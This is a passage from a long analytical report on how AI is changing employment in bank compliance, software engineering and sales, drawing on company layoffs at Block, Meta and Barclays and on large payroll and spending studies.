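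After the 2008 financial crisis, banks hired large numbers of compliance staff while authorities imposed $321 billion in fines, according to The Star's *Banks trimming compliance staff as US$321bil in fines abate*. By 2017 the fines were easing, and banks began to cut compliance jobs for the first time since the crisis. Royal Bank of Scotland prepared to cut as many as 2,000 jobs that involved checking new customers as it digitised the process.

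Technology and weaker enforcement arrived together, so their separate effects in this episode are unclear. They may have reinforced each other, since a bank that worries less about fines can take more risk with a new system. Banks were already replacing compliance staff with software five years before ChatGPT appeared. A new wave of fines could lead them to hire more compliance staff even as their tools improve.

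Where the law fixes the number of checks, a bank won't do more of them just because each one costs less. But many rules only require a bank to take reasonable steps, so it has to choose the threshold at which its software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more crime but also produces more false alarms, which the bank can more easily afford when investigations are cheaper.

The 32 analysts in the earlier example might investigate 1,000 alerts a week and find 50 cases worth reporting. If the bank lowered its threshold to get another 1,000 alerts, it might find only ten more cases. At an hour per alert, each extra case would take 100 hours of work. If AI gathered the evidence, each would take 25 hours, which the bank may consider worthwhile.

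With twice as many alerts as at the old threshold, the bank would need 16 analysts instead of eight, which is still only half the original team of 32. To keep all 32, it would need four times as many alerts, most of which would probably be false. If AI also dismissed false alarms before they reached an analyst, even four times as many alerts would not occupy the whole team.

Regulators could raise the minimum as well. Once a bank can review a low-risk customer in minutes, a regulator may ask why it does so only every few years. More frequent reviews would take up some of the time saved, though AI would presumably do most of the extra work.

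Rules on AI create compliance work too. A bank normally tests a new compliance system alongside the old one to show that its results are predictable, and KPMG points out that this is difficult with AI whose behaviour changes as it receives new data. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of regulators said it was important or critical that firms could explain what their AI does. Only half of firms had adopted methods for this, and about two-thirds were not monitoring their AI for bias. If regulators require explanations or bias monitoring, many firms will have more compliance work to do.

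The rules are also still changing. PwC summarises a UK review that recommends adapting regulation as AI becomes more autonomous and clarifying how senior managers' existing duties apply to AI. TABInsights expects banks to hire more people to test AI models, audit their use and oversee outside suppliers, although few banks have many such jobs now. This work needs different skills from clearing alerts, so many of the analysts whose work AI takes over may not get the new jobs. Banks can also use AI for some of the testing.

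### Bank headcounts and the sceptics

Official employment statistics are of limited help in measuring these effects. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups compliance officers in all industries into one occupation, which also includes customs brokers and coroners. Someone who clears AML alerts may be counted under a different occupation. Headcounts for whole banks are easier to find, and sceptics use them to argue that AI has not yet replaced many bank workers.

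In *AI layoff bubble*, Mousavizadeh and Ayles report that eight of the top ten banks in Evident's ranking of AI use kept or increased their headcount in 2025. The top 15 grew three times as fast as the average bank, while the lowest-ranked banks shrank. This suggests that heavy use of AI had not led to large overall job cuts by then. It doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because profitable banks can afford both AI and new staff.

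Longer records also show little change in total employment. TABInsights added up the staff of 25 of the world's largest banks:

| Year | Employees |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 4.33 million |
| 2021 | 4.22 million |
| 2024 | 4.36 million |
| 2025 | 4.35 million |

The number of compliance jobs can change a lot without much effect on banks' total headcount. Total headcount fell by 2.5% between 2011 and 2021, although much of the boom in compliance hiring took place in those years. Compliance jobs could now be falling with equally little effect on the total if banks are hiring technology staff and advisers.

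TABInsights argues that banks are using technology to do more with about the same number of people, and points out that most banks have increased revenue per employee. But revenue per employee can rise even when total revenue doesn't. HSBC's rose 33% between 2011 and 2025 while its headcount fell 28%, so its total revenue must have fallen by about 4%. HSBC also sold businesses in that period, so some of the jobs it lost continued under other owners.

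The sceptics also think banks have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In *It's not the AI, stupid*, Mousavizadeh and Ayles call AI a scapegoat, because investors ask fewer questions about costs and management when a bank attributes its layoffs to AI. They argue that banks have mostly added AI to existing processes, which saves each employee some time but rarely replaces a whole job. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan also said in May 2026 that companies may use AI to cover up earlier overhiring (Short's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026)). Hong Kong's banking regulator reportedly asked Standard Chartered whether AI was a pretext for its cuts (凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026)).

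Plans announced since then make AI's role harder to dismiss, even if banks exaggerate it. In October Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce, under its 2026 restructuring programme. About 60% of the restructuring relates to support functions (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*). The bank said it needs fewer software developers because AI makes its staff more productive. It also has about 10% fewer employees per branch than a year ago, so the reductions are not confined to cost centres.

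Winters presents Standard Chartered's cuts as nothing new. At a conference in Hong Kong in November 2026, he said the bank had automated about 25,000 jobs since he joined 11 years earlier and had replaced them with other jobs, so it still employed about 100,000 people. Kapilashrami had put the workforce at just over 81,000 in August, so Winters's total may include contractors.

If the 25,000 figure is right, the bank has been automating about 2,300 jobs a year, more than the 1,600 a year it now plans to cut from its corporate functions. But the planned cuts are a net reduction, whereas in the past the bank filled new jobs to make up for the ones it automated. Its back-office workforce could shrink even if automation doesn't speed up, because the bank would be creating fewer new back-office jobs.

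## Software engineers and salespeople: do revenue jobs expand?

The evidence from 2026 that AI expands revenue jobs is weaker than proponents suggest for software engineers and salespeople, the examples they name most often. Employers advertised more engineering jobs than a year earlier but hired fewer than half as many engineers as in 2022, and some very profitable companies dismissed engineers who build the products those companies sell. Official US counts show two sales occupations shrinking, although companies still seem to want people who negotiate with business customers.

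### Where an engineer is a cost

An engineer at a software company makes the product, so when she finishes a feature early, the company can start charging for it sooner. An engineer at a hospital might do nearly identical work on the appointments system, but the hospital earns its money by treating patients and counts his salary as a cost. Barclays, which says it needs fewer software developers, is more like the hospital than the software company.

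Aaron Levie's argument about cheaper software is mostly about employers like the hospital. He told O'Reilly (2026) that engineers have so far worked mainly at technology companies, and that he expects AI to spread them across the rest of the economy, including into work for marketing, legal and accounting departments. Much of the growth would then be in cost centres. Engineering jobs could therefore grow as Levie expects, but for a different reason than the common forecast gives.

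Box's hiring is therefore a poor test of his argument, because Box sells software and had good reasons to employ engineers before AI. A better test is whether manufacturers and hospitals end up with more engineers than they have now.

### Postings, hires and seniority

The best-known evidence for growth is a count of job openings. Allwork.Space's *AI Projects Are Driving Demand for Software Engineers, Not Cuts* (April 2026) reported over 67,000 open software engineering roles, the most in three years. The figure comes from TrueUp, which tracks about 9,000 technology companies. The comparison starts from a slump, because three years earlier the industry was in the middle of its post-pandemic layoffs.

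Growth in engineering openings has also nearly stopped. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) uses the same TrueUp data to show that openings grew 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the past year. Technology companies had fewer open engineering roles in November than in March.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US software job postings across all kinds of employers rose almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026. Postings for all jobs fell 7% over the same period.

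| Measure of demand for software engineers | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US postings on Indeed | February 2025 to mid-2026 | +15% |
| US postings on Indeed | February 2020 to mid-2026 | −27.5% |
| Openings at technology companies worldwide | Year to November 2026 | +2.5% |
| Engineers hired in the US | 2022 peak to the year ending April 2026 | −53% |

Software postings on Indeed rose from about 63 to 72.5 on an index where February 2020 is 100, recovering roughly a quarter of the shortfall. Indeed Hiring Lab thinks the timing of the Claude Code launch is too striking to ignore, but says it doesn't prove a causal link. The occupations most exposed to AI had generally lost the most postings since 2022, and over the past year they generally regained the most. Their decline began before ChatGPT, and an ordinary recovery would produce much the same pattern. But 37% of the increase in software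 postings came from jobs with AI in the title, so AI has at least created some demand for people who work on it.

Postings rose across all employers but stalled at technology companies, as one would expect from Levie's argument if demand is spreading to other industries. The comparison is rough because Indeed's figures cover the US and end in June, while TrueUp's are global and run to November.

Hiring figures are gloomier. Rachitsky cites data from Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes: US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Since January 2024, openings have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. Rachitsky attributes this to good engineers getting harder to find. Employers may also be leaving adverts up for months while they wait for someone with exactly the right AI experience. Hiring can fall without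 any loss of jobs, because a company has fewer people to replace when fewer quit.

Official statistics don't settle whether software employment is growing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software developers and computer programmers separately. In O'Reilly's view in spring 2026, AI's effect depends on which job code one looks at. He thought entry-level work was really changing, but that the effect on total software employment was still unclear.

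The split by seniority is clearer. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) contrasts the 15% rise in listings with a 20% fall in employment among young developers. Senior engineers decide what to build and judge whether it works, while juniors used to write the small, well-specified pieces of code that AI now writes. Juniors and seniors often work on the same team and product, so the cost-centre or revenue-centre label can't explain why demand for them differs.

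### Block's 4,000 jobs

Block owns Square, which lets shops take card payments, and Cash App, a consumer payments app. Its engineers build both products, so the forecast implies that their jobs should be fairly safe. On 26 February 2026 Block (2026) announced that it would cut its workforce by more than 40%, from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Yet VentureBeat reported that the company's gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) had grown 24% in the latest quarter.

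Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). Burleigh (2026) reports in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* that Block's leaders tried the latest AI models over the Christmas holidays and came back convinced that the company had to shrink. They then asked how few people Block would need to keep its services running, comply with its regulators and deliver the growth it had promised investors. Dorsey said they kept some spare staff in case they had made mistakes, and admitted that they had made some.

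Amrita Ahuja, who runs Block's finances and operations, gave a slightly different account in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). She said managers had no percentage target from the top and planned the cuts around three things they had to protect: reliable systems, compliance and risk management, and the ability to build the planned products. Compliance is usually a cost centre, but it had the same priority as product development.

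Block gave few details about whose jobs it cut. The best clue is its estimate of the savings, which suggests that many of the jobs were not in support. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that the company expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year. Spread over 4,000 jobs, that is $200,000 to $225,000 each, several times what a support agent costs. Josh Bersin's *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026), a critique by a human resources analyst, guesses instead that many of the jobs were in support.

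Block's spending on product development, where most engineers' pay would appear, fell 11% to $636 million in the third quarter, according to 蕃新聞's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). At that rate, Block saves a little over $300 million a year on product development, more than a third of the total savings expected. Fortune (2026) reported that even people hired to work on AI lost their jobs. Some of the others were probably managers, since Dorsey has also blamed a chain of command that slowed information (Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026)).

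Block's next round of cuts looked more like the common forecast. In February Dorsey had argued for a single large cut because repeated rounds damage morale, but on 4 November Block told more staff that they would lose their jobs. Baller Alert, relaying Business Insider, names customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations as the affected areas. All three are ordinarily cost centres, though Block had said in February that it would protect risk work. The internal notice mentioned better tools for routine tasks but not AI.

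### Overhiring at Block

Critics said Block was correcting earlier overhiring. One critic, Will Slaughter, noted that headcount had grown from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 three years later, so the cut reversed less than half of the increase. Zachary Gunn, an analyst at an investment bank specialising in financial technology, blamed the cuts on a business that had been "bloated for so long", according to The Star's *Jack Dorsey’s 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026). Block's share price had fallen by about 40% since the start of 2025, which gave it another reason to save money. Bersin adds that its gross margin was less than half that of Visa, Mastercard or Shopify.

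Dorsey conceded that Block had overhired during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said the company had fixed this by mid-2024. Ahuja cites gross profit per employee as evidence. It stayed near $500,000 for years, then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Block aims for $2 million in 2026.

Gross profit per employee can't show whether AI or overhiring explains the cut. If a company dismisses 40% of its staff and loses no business, the measure rises by two-thirds, whether AI now does their work or they never had enough to do. Some of the earlier improvement also came from layoffs, since Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025.

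Block's own productivity figure is a better test. Ahuja said developer productivity had improved by 40% since September, though Estrada's wording leaves some doubt about whether the figure measures engineers' output or their use of AI tools. If it measures output, and everyone at Block gained as much as the developers, the company could do the same work with 29% fewer people (1/1.4 = 0.71). If the work also grew by 18%, in line with the gross profit Block expected for the year, it could manage with only 16% fewer (1.18/1.4 = 0.84). The rest of Block's cut of more than 40% must come from earlier overhiring, fewer layers of management or gains Block hoped AI would bring later.

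Dorsey's letter to staff partly supports the last explanation, because he emphasised what he expected AI to do more than the jobs it had already replaced. The Star cites a survey of executives that found the same pattern elsewhere: layoffs attributed to AI were made almost entirely in anticipation of gains. Block may also have cut too deeply in places. Gizmodo reported that Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who left, said Block had offered her a 75% pay rise to stay.

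The business has done well since. Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reports that Dorsey said in August the company was developing and shipping products faster than before. Third-quarter gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, but most of that profit comes from products that the larger workforce built. Cash App's gross profit rose 27% while its active accounts rose only 4%, so the growth came mainly from earning more per customer, and Cash App's lending had been growing very quickly before the cuts. It may take a year or two to learn whether 6,000 people can develop new products as well as 10,000 did.

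Like Salesforce, Block now has a commercial reason to credit AI. In November it launched Builderlab, which sells Block's internal AI tools to other companies.

### Meta and Visa

Block's history of overhiring makes it an awkward test case, but Meta also cut engineers. In May 2026, Meta laid off about 10% of its staff and a similar share of its engineers, while revenue and profit were at record levels (Orosz, in *The Pulse*). Orosz reported in another issue that Meta also moved 20% to 30% of its software engineers to data labelling with almost no notice. Data labelling produces examples for training AI and is much more routine than engineering. The engineers who moved still had jobs at a company with growing revenue, but many no longer did the work that made them revenue staff.

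Visa reportedly decided in July to cut about 2,600 jobs, or 7% of its workforce, mostly in technology and product teams. According to the headline of PYMNTS's *Visa Cuts 2,600 Tech Jobs to Fund Stablecoin and B2B Growth* (2026), the cuts were meant to fund growth in digital currencies and business payments. Visa was apparently moving money from one revenue activity to another, which it could do without AI. By August, technology companies had laid off more people than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026), but that total doesn't separate engineers from other employees.

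### What the official counts show for sales

Sales includes both routine and negotiated selling. Telemarketers who work from a script, clerks who take a shop's weekly order and junior representatives who email strangers to ask for a meeting all do routine selling. Negotiated selling involves working out what a business needs and agreeing a price and contract, sometimes over many months. The routine work should be much easier for AI to do.

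According to the Daily Herald article on the official US counts, wholesale and manufacturing representatives who sell non-technical products lost 28,670 jobs in the year to May 2025. That was a fall of 2.3%, about half the rate for customer service. These representatives handle both routine and negotiated sales. One might take a grocer's repeat order for tinned tomatoes, then negotiate a discount in exchange for a better place on the shelf. The decline fits the idea that routine sales work disappears first, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause, because wholesalers were moving repeat orders to websites long before generative AI.

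Sales engineers, the other occupation, do not fit the pattern. They explain complicated equipment or software to business buyers and help design what they purchase, which is among the kinds of selling least like order taking. Their number fell 13.2% between May 2022 and May 2025. Buyers may now ask AI some of the technical questions they used to ask sales engineers. But the period begins at the peak of the technology hiring boom, and when companies buy less equipment and software, sellers need fewer people to explain it.

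Both occupations are on the bureau's list of jobs it expected AI to affect. The list was not meant to represent the whole profession, so these two may have done worse than sales jobs in general.

### How AI sales agents work

An AI sales agent does the early part of a sale. Suppose the appliance maker wants to sell commercial dishwashers to restaurants. The agent searches for restaurants that have recently opened, finds out who runs each one and writes to them. When an owner replies, it answers simple questions, such as whether the machine fits under a counter, and asks about kitchen size, budget and timing. If the answers look promising, it books a meeting with a salesperson and puts a summary in the customer database.

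The agent usually hands over to a person when the customer asks for something that would commit the company. A chain that wants 40 machines will ask for a discount, a maintenance contract and perhaps a penalty for late delivery, and someone with authority has to agree to these terms. Salesforce's system for contacting leads follows this pattern. Small online purchases involve no negotiation, so an agent such as Javo's can take the shopper through to checkout.

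Whether giving first contact to AI adds jobs depends on how many good meetings the AI finds. Suppose ten junior representatives book 200 meetings a month for ten account executives, each of whom can handle 20. The company then gives first contact to AI and keeps two of the juniors to supervise it.

| Worthwhile meetings a month | Junior staff | Account executives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, before AI | 10 | 10 | 20 |
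| 200, with AI | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 300, with AI | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 360, with AI | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The AI has to find 80% more worthwhile meetings before total employment recovers. Sending more emails may not produce them, especially if rival companies' agents are doing the same. Even in the last row, eight of the ten juniors have lost their jobs, and account executives often start out as junior representatives. BCG uses the same logic to forecast that junior sales roles will decline and senior ones will last.

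### Selling in person

Block offers some evidence that companies still want people for the later part of a sale. In early March, within a month of Block announcing its cuts, Ahuja told Estrada that she expected to keep hiring in sales and AI-focused engineering because both were directly tied to revenue growth and new products. Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says the company continued to expand field sales, in which representatives visit shops and restaurants. The value of payments through Square in the US grew 10% that quarter, the fastest rate in three years.

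The expansion has continued. *Block's spending rise despite 40% workforce cut leaves analysts weighing growth prospects*, from The Block, a news site unrelated to the company, reports that Block's adjusted operating expenses should rise slightly in the second half of 2026, to $4.56 billion, partly because of investment in sales. Not all of this spending creates jobs at Block. The shareholder letter also mentions new independent sales organisations, which are outside firms that sign up merchants for Block and employ their own salespeople.

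Demand is also strong for forward deployed engineers, who work directly with a customer to adapt a product to that customer's systems. Orosz, who compares the current version of the job to consulting, described "massive demand" for them at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026. The job overlaps with that of sales engineers, so some technical selling may be moving to a new job title, but the official counts end too early to show whether it is.

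### Routine work or limited demand

Classifying software engineering as a revenue job did little to protect it. Meta and Block both laid off people who build their products while sales were growing. Block then added field salespeople, so it cut engineers and expanded its sales staff even though both groups bring in revenue.

How routine the work is explains most of the differences within each occupation. It accounts for the weak demand for junior developers alongside rising demand for senior ones, and it fits the slow decline in sales jobs that involve repeat orders. It also fits Block's November cuts, where the notice referred to routine tasks. It does not explain the sales engineers well, or Block's February cuts, which apparently removed many expensive specialists.

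Limited demand explains those two better. For sales engineers, the limit was probably how much technology businesses wanted to buy after 2022. Block's customers were buying more, but its leaders took the planned growth as fixed and asked for the smallest number of people who could deliver it. The helpline manager reasons the same way about a year's calls. As Levie would expect, Block has added some new projects, including a restaurant ordering kiosk and a speech model, but it is spending less on product development than a year ago.

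## What payroll and spending records show across thousands of firms

Block cut engineers and hired salespeople, but we can't tell from one company what employers usually do. Two large US studies from the summer of 2026 cover thousands of firms, and their findings seem to conflict. In one, companies that spent heavily on AI went on to employ more people, including more customer service staff. In the other, young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell further behind others of their age.

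### Matching AI payments to headcount

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a finance platform that handles companies' card spending and bills, to track when each firm began paying for AI and how much it spent. The paper matches 21,559 US firms to headcount estimates from Revelio Labs, which are based on public online career profiles. The monthly data run from January 2021 to February 2026.

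The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. They ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those months and treated the top third as heavy spenders.

| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
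| Median headcount growth, previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |

Adopters were already growing faster than other firms, so comparing the two directly would make AI look beneficial even if it had no effect. The researchers therefore compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, and adjusted for industry. If one firm started paying for AI in January 2024 and another in January 2025, the second firm's growth during 2024 suggests how the first would have grown without AI.

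### Growth in sales and in support

The next table gives the average difference in headcount over the two years after adoption. None of the changes at light spenders is statistically significant.

| Function | Usual type of centre | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Revenue | +10.3% | −0.5% |
| Administration | Cost | +7.8% | −0.1% |
| Engineering | Depends on the employer | +7.3% | −0.4% |
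| Customer service | Cost | +6.3% | −2.0% |
| Marketing | Depends on the employer | +5.7%, weakly significant | +1.4% |
| Finance | Cost | +4.6%, weakly significant | −1.2% |
| Operations | Cost | +2.2%, not significant | 0.0% |
| All employees | | +10.2% | −0.6% |

Whether a function grew was more closely related to how much the firm spent on AI than to whether the function earns revenue. At firms that spent heavily on AI, sales, customer service and administration all grew, although under a simple cost-centre rule only sales would grow and the other two would shrink. Administration grew about as much as engineering at these firms. At firms that spent little, neither sales nor customer service changed clearly.

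Sales headcount grew more than customer service headcount at heavy spenders, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. Customer service also rose by 0.5 percentage points as a share of these firms' staff, a weakly significant result. Its share rose even though its estimated growth was lower than that of total headcount. This mismatch probably arises because the researchers added one to every count for individual functions, so that they could include firms with nobody in a function, which understates growth in small teams. A rise from an average of 2 support agents to 2.2 is 10%, but it would appear as about 6.5%.

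The results for light spenders support the forecast slightly. Customer service fell by 0.27 percentage points as a share of their staff, or about half a job at a firm with 193 employees.

AI may still have saved support labour at the firms that grew. Suppose a firm's customer contacts rose by 10%, in line with its headcount, and AI let each agent handle 15% more of them, as in the experiment at the software company. The firm would then need 4% fewer agents. But support teams at heavy spenders grew, so either AI saved less time than that or contacts rose faster than headcount. The data don't include the volume of work, so we can't tell which happened.

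### Did AI cause the growth?

Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, which published the study, and the third works for Revelio Labs. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a letter announcing the results, reports that companies that use AI grow their headcount by 10%. The letter later attributes the gains entirely to heavy spenders, but its headline omits the 70% of adopters that showed no clear growth.

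Those light spenders also employ far more people, about 770,000 compared with 44,000 at heavy spenders, based on multiplying the number of firms by their average size. If the percentages applied equally to large and small firms, heavy spenders would have added about 4,500 jobs. The estimated change at light spenders, −0.6%, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but a decline of that size would cancel the gain almost exactly. The study therefore can't show whether adopters as a whole ended up with more jobs.

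The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The estimated difference at heavy spenders grows to about 32% after 18 months and 57% after two years, although the two-year figure is based on few firms. The average heavy spender initially paid about $900 a month for AI, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* questions whether such modest spending could cause so much hiring.

A start-up that has just raised money might buy AI tools and hire staff in the same year without one causing the other. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of other firms. Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later only partly solves this problem, because a firm that adopts next year may not have raised its money yet. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, heavy spenders' total headcount already differed significantly from the comparison firms'. Their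 sales and customer service headcounts did not differ significantly in any of those months.

Companies that adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces, are unusual too. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined its records in *How Organizations Use AI* and found that public companies that adopted it were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and spent more intensively on research.

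The Ramp gains also come mainly from one sector. Heavy spenders in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies, grew by 13.4%. No other sector had a statistically significant gain, and the estimate for finance and insurance was slightly negative. This fits the derived-demand formula, since engineers' pay is a large part of the cost of software.

Even if AI caused the growth, some of it may have been business taken from rivals. The study would record one company's growth but might not record its rivals' losses, so its results can't be added up to estimate the effect on the whole economy. Kharazian and colleagues say they don't know which uses of AI led to growth.

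### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could speed up. The two most exposed groups include occupations that earn revenue, such as telemarketers, sales managers and software developers, and occupations that don't, such as customer service representatives and compliance officers.

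Across all ages, the researchers found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed group it rose by about 4%.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

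The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Salesforce and JPMorgan also relied partly on not replacing people who left.

To see whether the way people use AI matters, the researchers used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, and as complementary use if the user works through the task with the AI. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's automation score was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4% lower growth for those aged 26 to 30. There was no clear relationship for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with employment among young people and a small positive one among workers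 over 40.

The highest automation category in the most recent Claude data includes sales managers as well as customer service representatives and accountants. If automation is what reduces hiring, some revenue jobs are at risk along with the cost jobs. But the scores describe how people use Claude, which may differ from how employers have set up their own systems.

### Customer service and software by age

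In payroll data, employment has followed nearly the same pattern in customer service, a typical cost job, and software development, a typical revenue job. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October 2026, the number of customer service representatives has fallen noticeably in the two youngest age groups (22 to 30) and grown in every older group. The number of software developers has fallen by a large amount at ages 22 to 25, fallen less in the next groups, and grown among older workers. The trend for stock clerks, whose work is less exposed to AI, differs little by age.

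The growth among older customer service workers is surprising because official counts show the whole occupation losing about a tenth of its jobs since 2023. The payroll sample includes only firms that stayed with ADP for the whole period, so it would miss jobs lost at a call centre that closed. It also has a larger share of big employers than the economy does. Support workers at these firms may have had safer jobs than most.

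### The payroll study's own caveats

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. They report several problems.

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. Young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. But the adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge people learn at college.

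Part of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took young people's employment in these jobs below its pre-pandemic position. The fall has continued long after interest rates peaked.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, so the result is more secure for these industries than for the whole economy.

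*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study, also reports that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring. This matters for the comparison with the Ramp study, which examines differences between firms.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies cover different workers. The heavy spenders in Ramp's data are mostly small firms, and together they employ about 1% as many people as the firms in ADP's payroll sample. The ADP sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees and none founded after the study period began. If young people are moving from large employers to fast-growing start-ups, Ramp's data would show the gains and ADP's would show the losses.

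The two studies also define junior workers differently. Entry-level headcount rose by 12% at Ramp's heavy spenders. Kharazian and colleagues define "entry-level" by the seniority of the job, whatever the worker's age or occupation, so a 40-year-old receptionist could count. The payroll study's 19% gap covers only workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

An invented example shows how the results could all be true. Suppose 1,000 young people work in customer support, 50 of them at firms that spend heavily on AI. Those firms expand their young support staff by 12%, to 56, while all other employers cut theirs by 12%, from 950 to 836. Total employment falls by 11%, although the heaviest users of AI are hiring. If the growing firms took customers from the others, AI could have caused both changes.

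Other research makes this explanation less certain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a study of résumés and job adverts in which Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. This directly contradicts the Ramp result. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in exposed jobs, but it was unrelated to whether their employers encouraged AI use. If AI caused the Danish decline, it is hard to see why employers' policies made no difference. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

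Exposure scores are also a weak guide to which jobs will grow because, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out, they don't account for how demand responds when AI makes the work cheaper.

### Freelancers, who don't appear in headcount

A company can employ more people while paying fewer outsiders, as Commonwealth Bank did in customer support. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's payment records to look for this pattern among freelancers. It tracks spending until late 2025 at firms that had paid for work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

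The share of these firms' total spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms had stopped using the marketplaces by 2025. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by about 3 cents of extra AI spending, compared with 30 cents in the next most reliant group.

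These ratios probably exaggerate the saving because they leave out the employees who now do the work with AI's help and the engineers who set up the tools. Stevens's sample also exaggerates the decline in freelancing. Every firm in it was using freelancers at the start, so some would have finished their projects and stopped anyway, while firms that began hiring freelancers later are left out. Comparing heavy and light users of freelancers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the heaviest users had the most room to cut.

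Stevens warns that the results don't show a fall in total demand for labour. They do suggest that the Ramp headcount figures miss some of the people AI replaces. Freelancers who write adverts and build websites help to bring in revenue, but companies can easily end their contracts and often give them well-defined tasks that suit AI.

### Rewriting jobs without cutting them

Headcount also doesn't measure changes in what people do at work. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied these changes in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, using a sample of 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They had one language model list the tasks in each advert and another judge whether AI could cut the time for each task by at least half. They then calculated each job's exposure to AI.

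Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Exposure can fall because an employer advertises fewer support jobs and more warehouse jobs, or because it still advertises support jobs but with tasks that are less routine, such as settling disputes instead of tracking parcels. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, and changes in tasks within the same kind of job for 39.5%. The rest came from the two happening together.

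About 71% of the change in senior jobs came from a shift in the mix of jobs that employers advertised. For junior jobs, employers changed both the mix and the tasks. A young person looking for a first job may therefore find fewer of the usual openings, and different work in those that remain.

A job advert shows what an employer asks for, which may not be what the new worker does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may also lead employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. And the adverts don't show which employers use AI. But if the 39.5% is even roughly right, counting the jobs in each function misses a large part of how employers are adjusting.

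### What the studies without clear job losses can rule out

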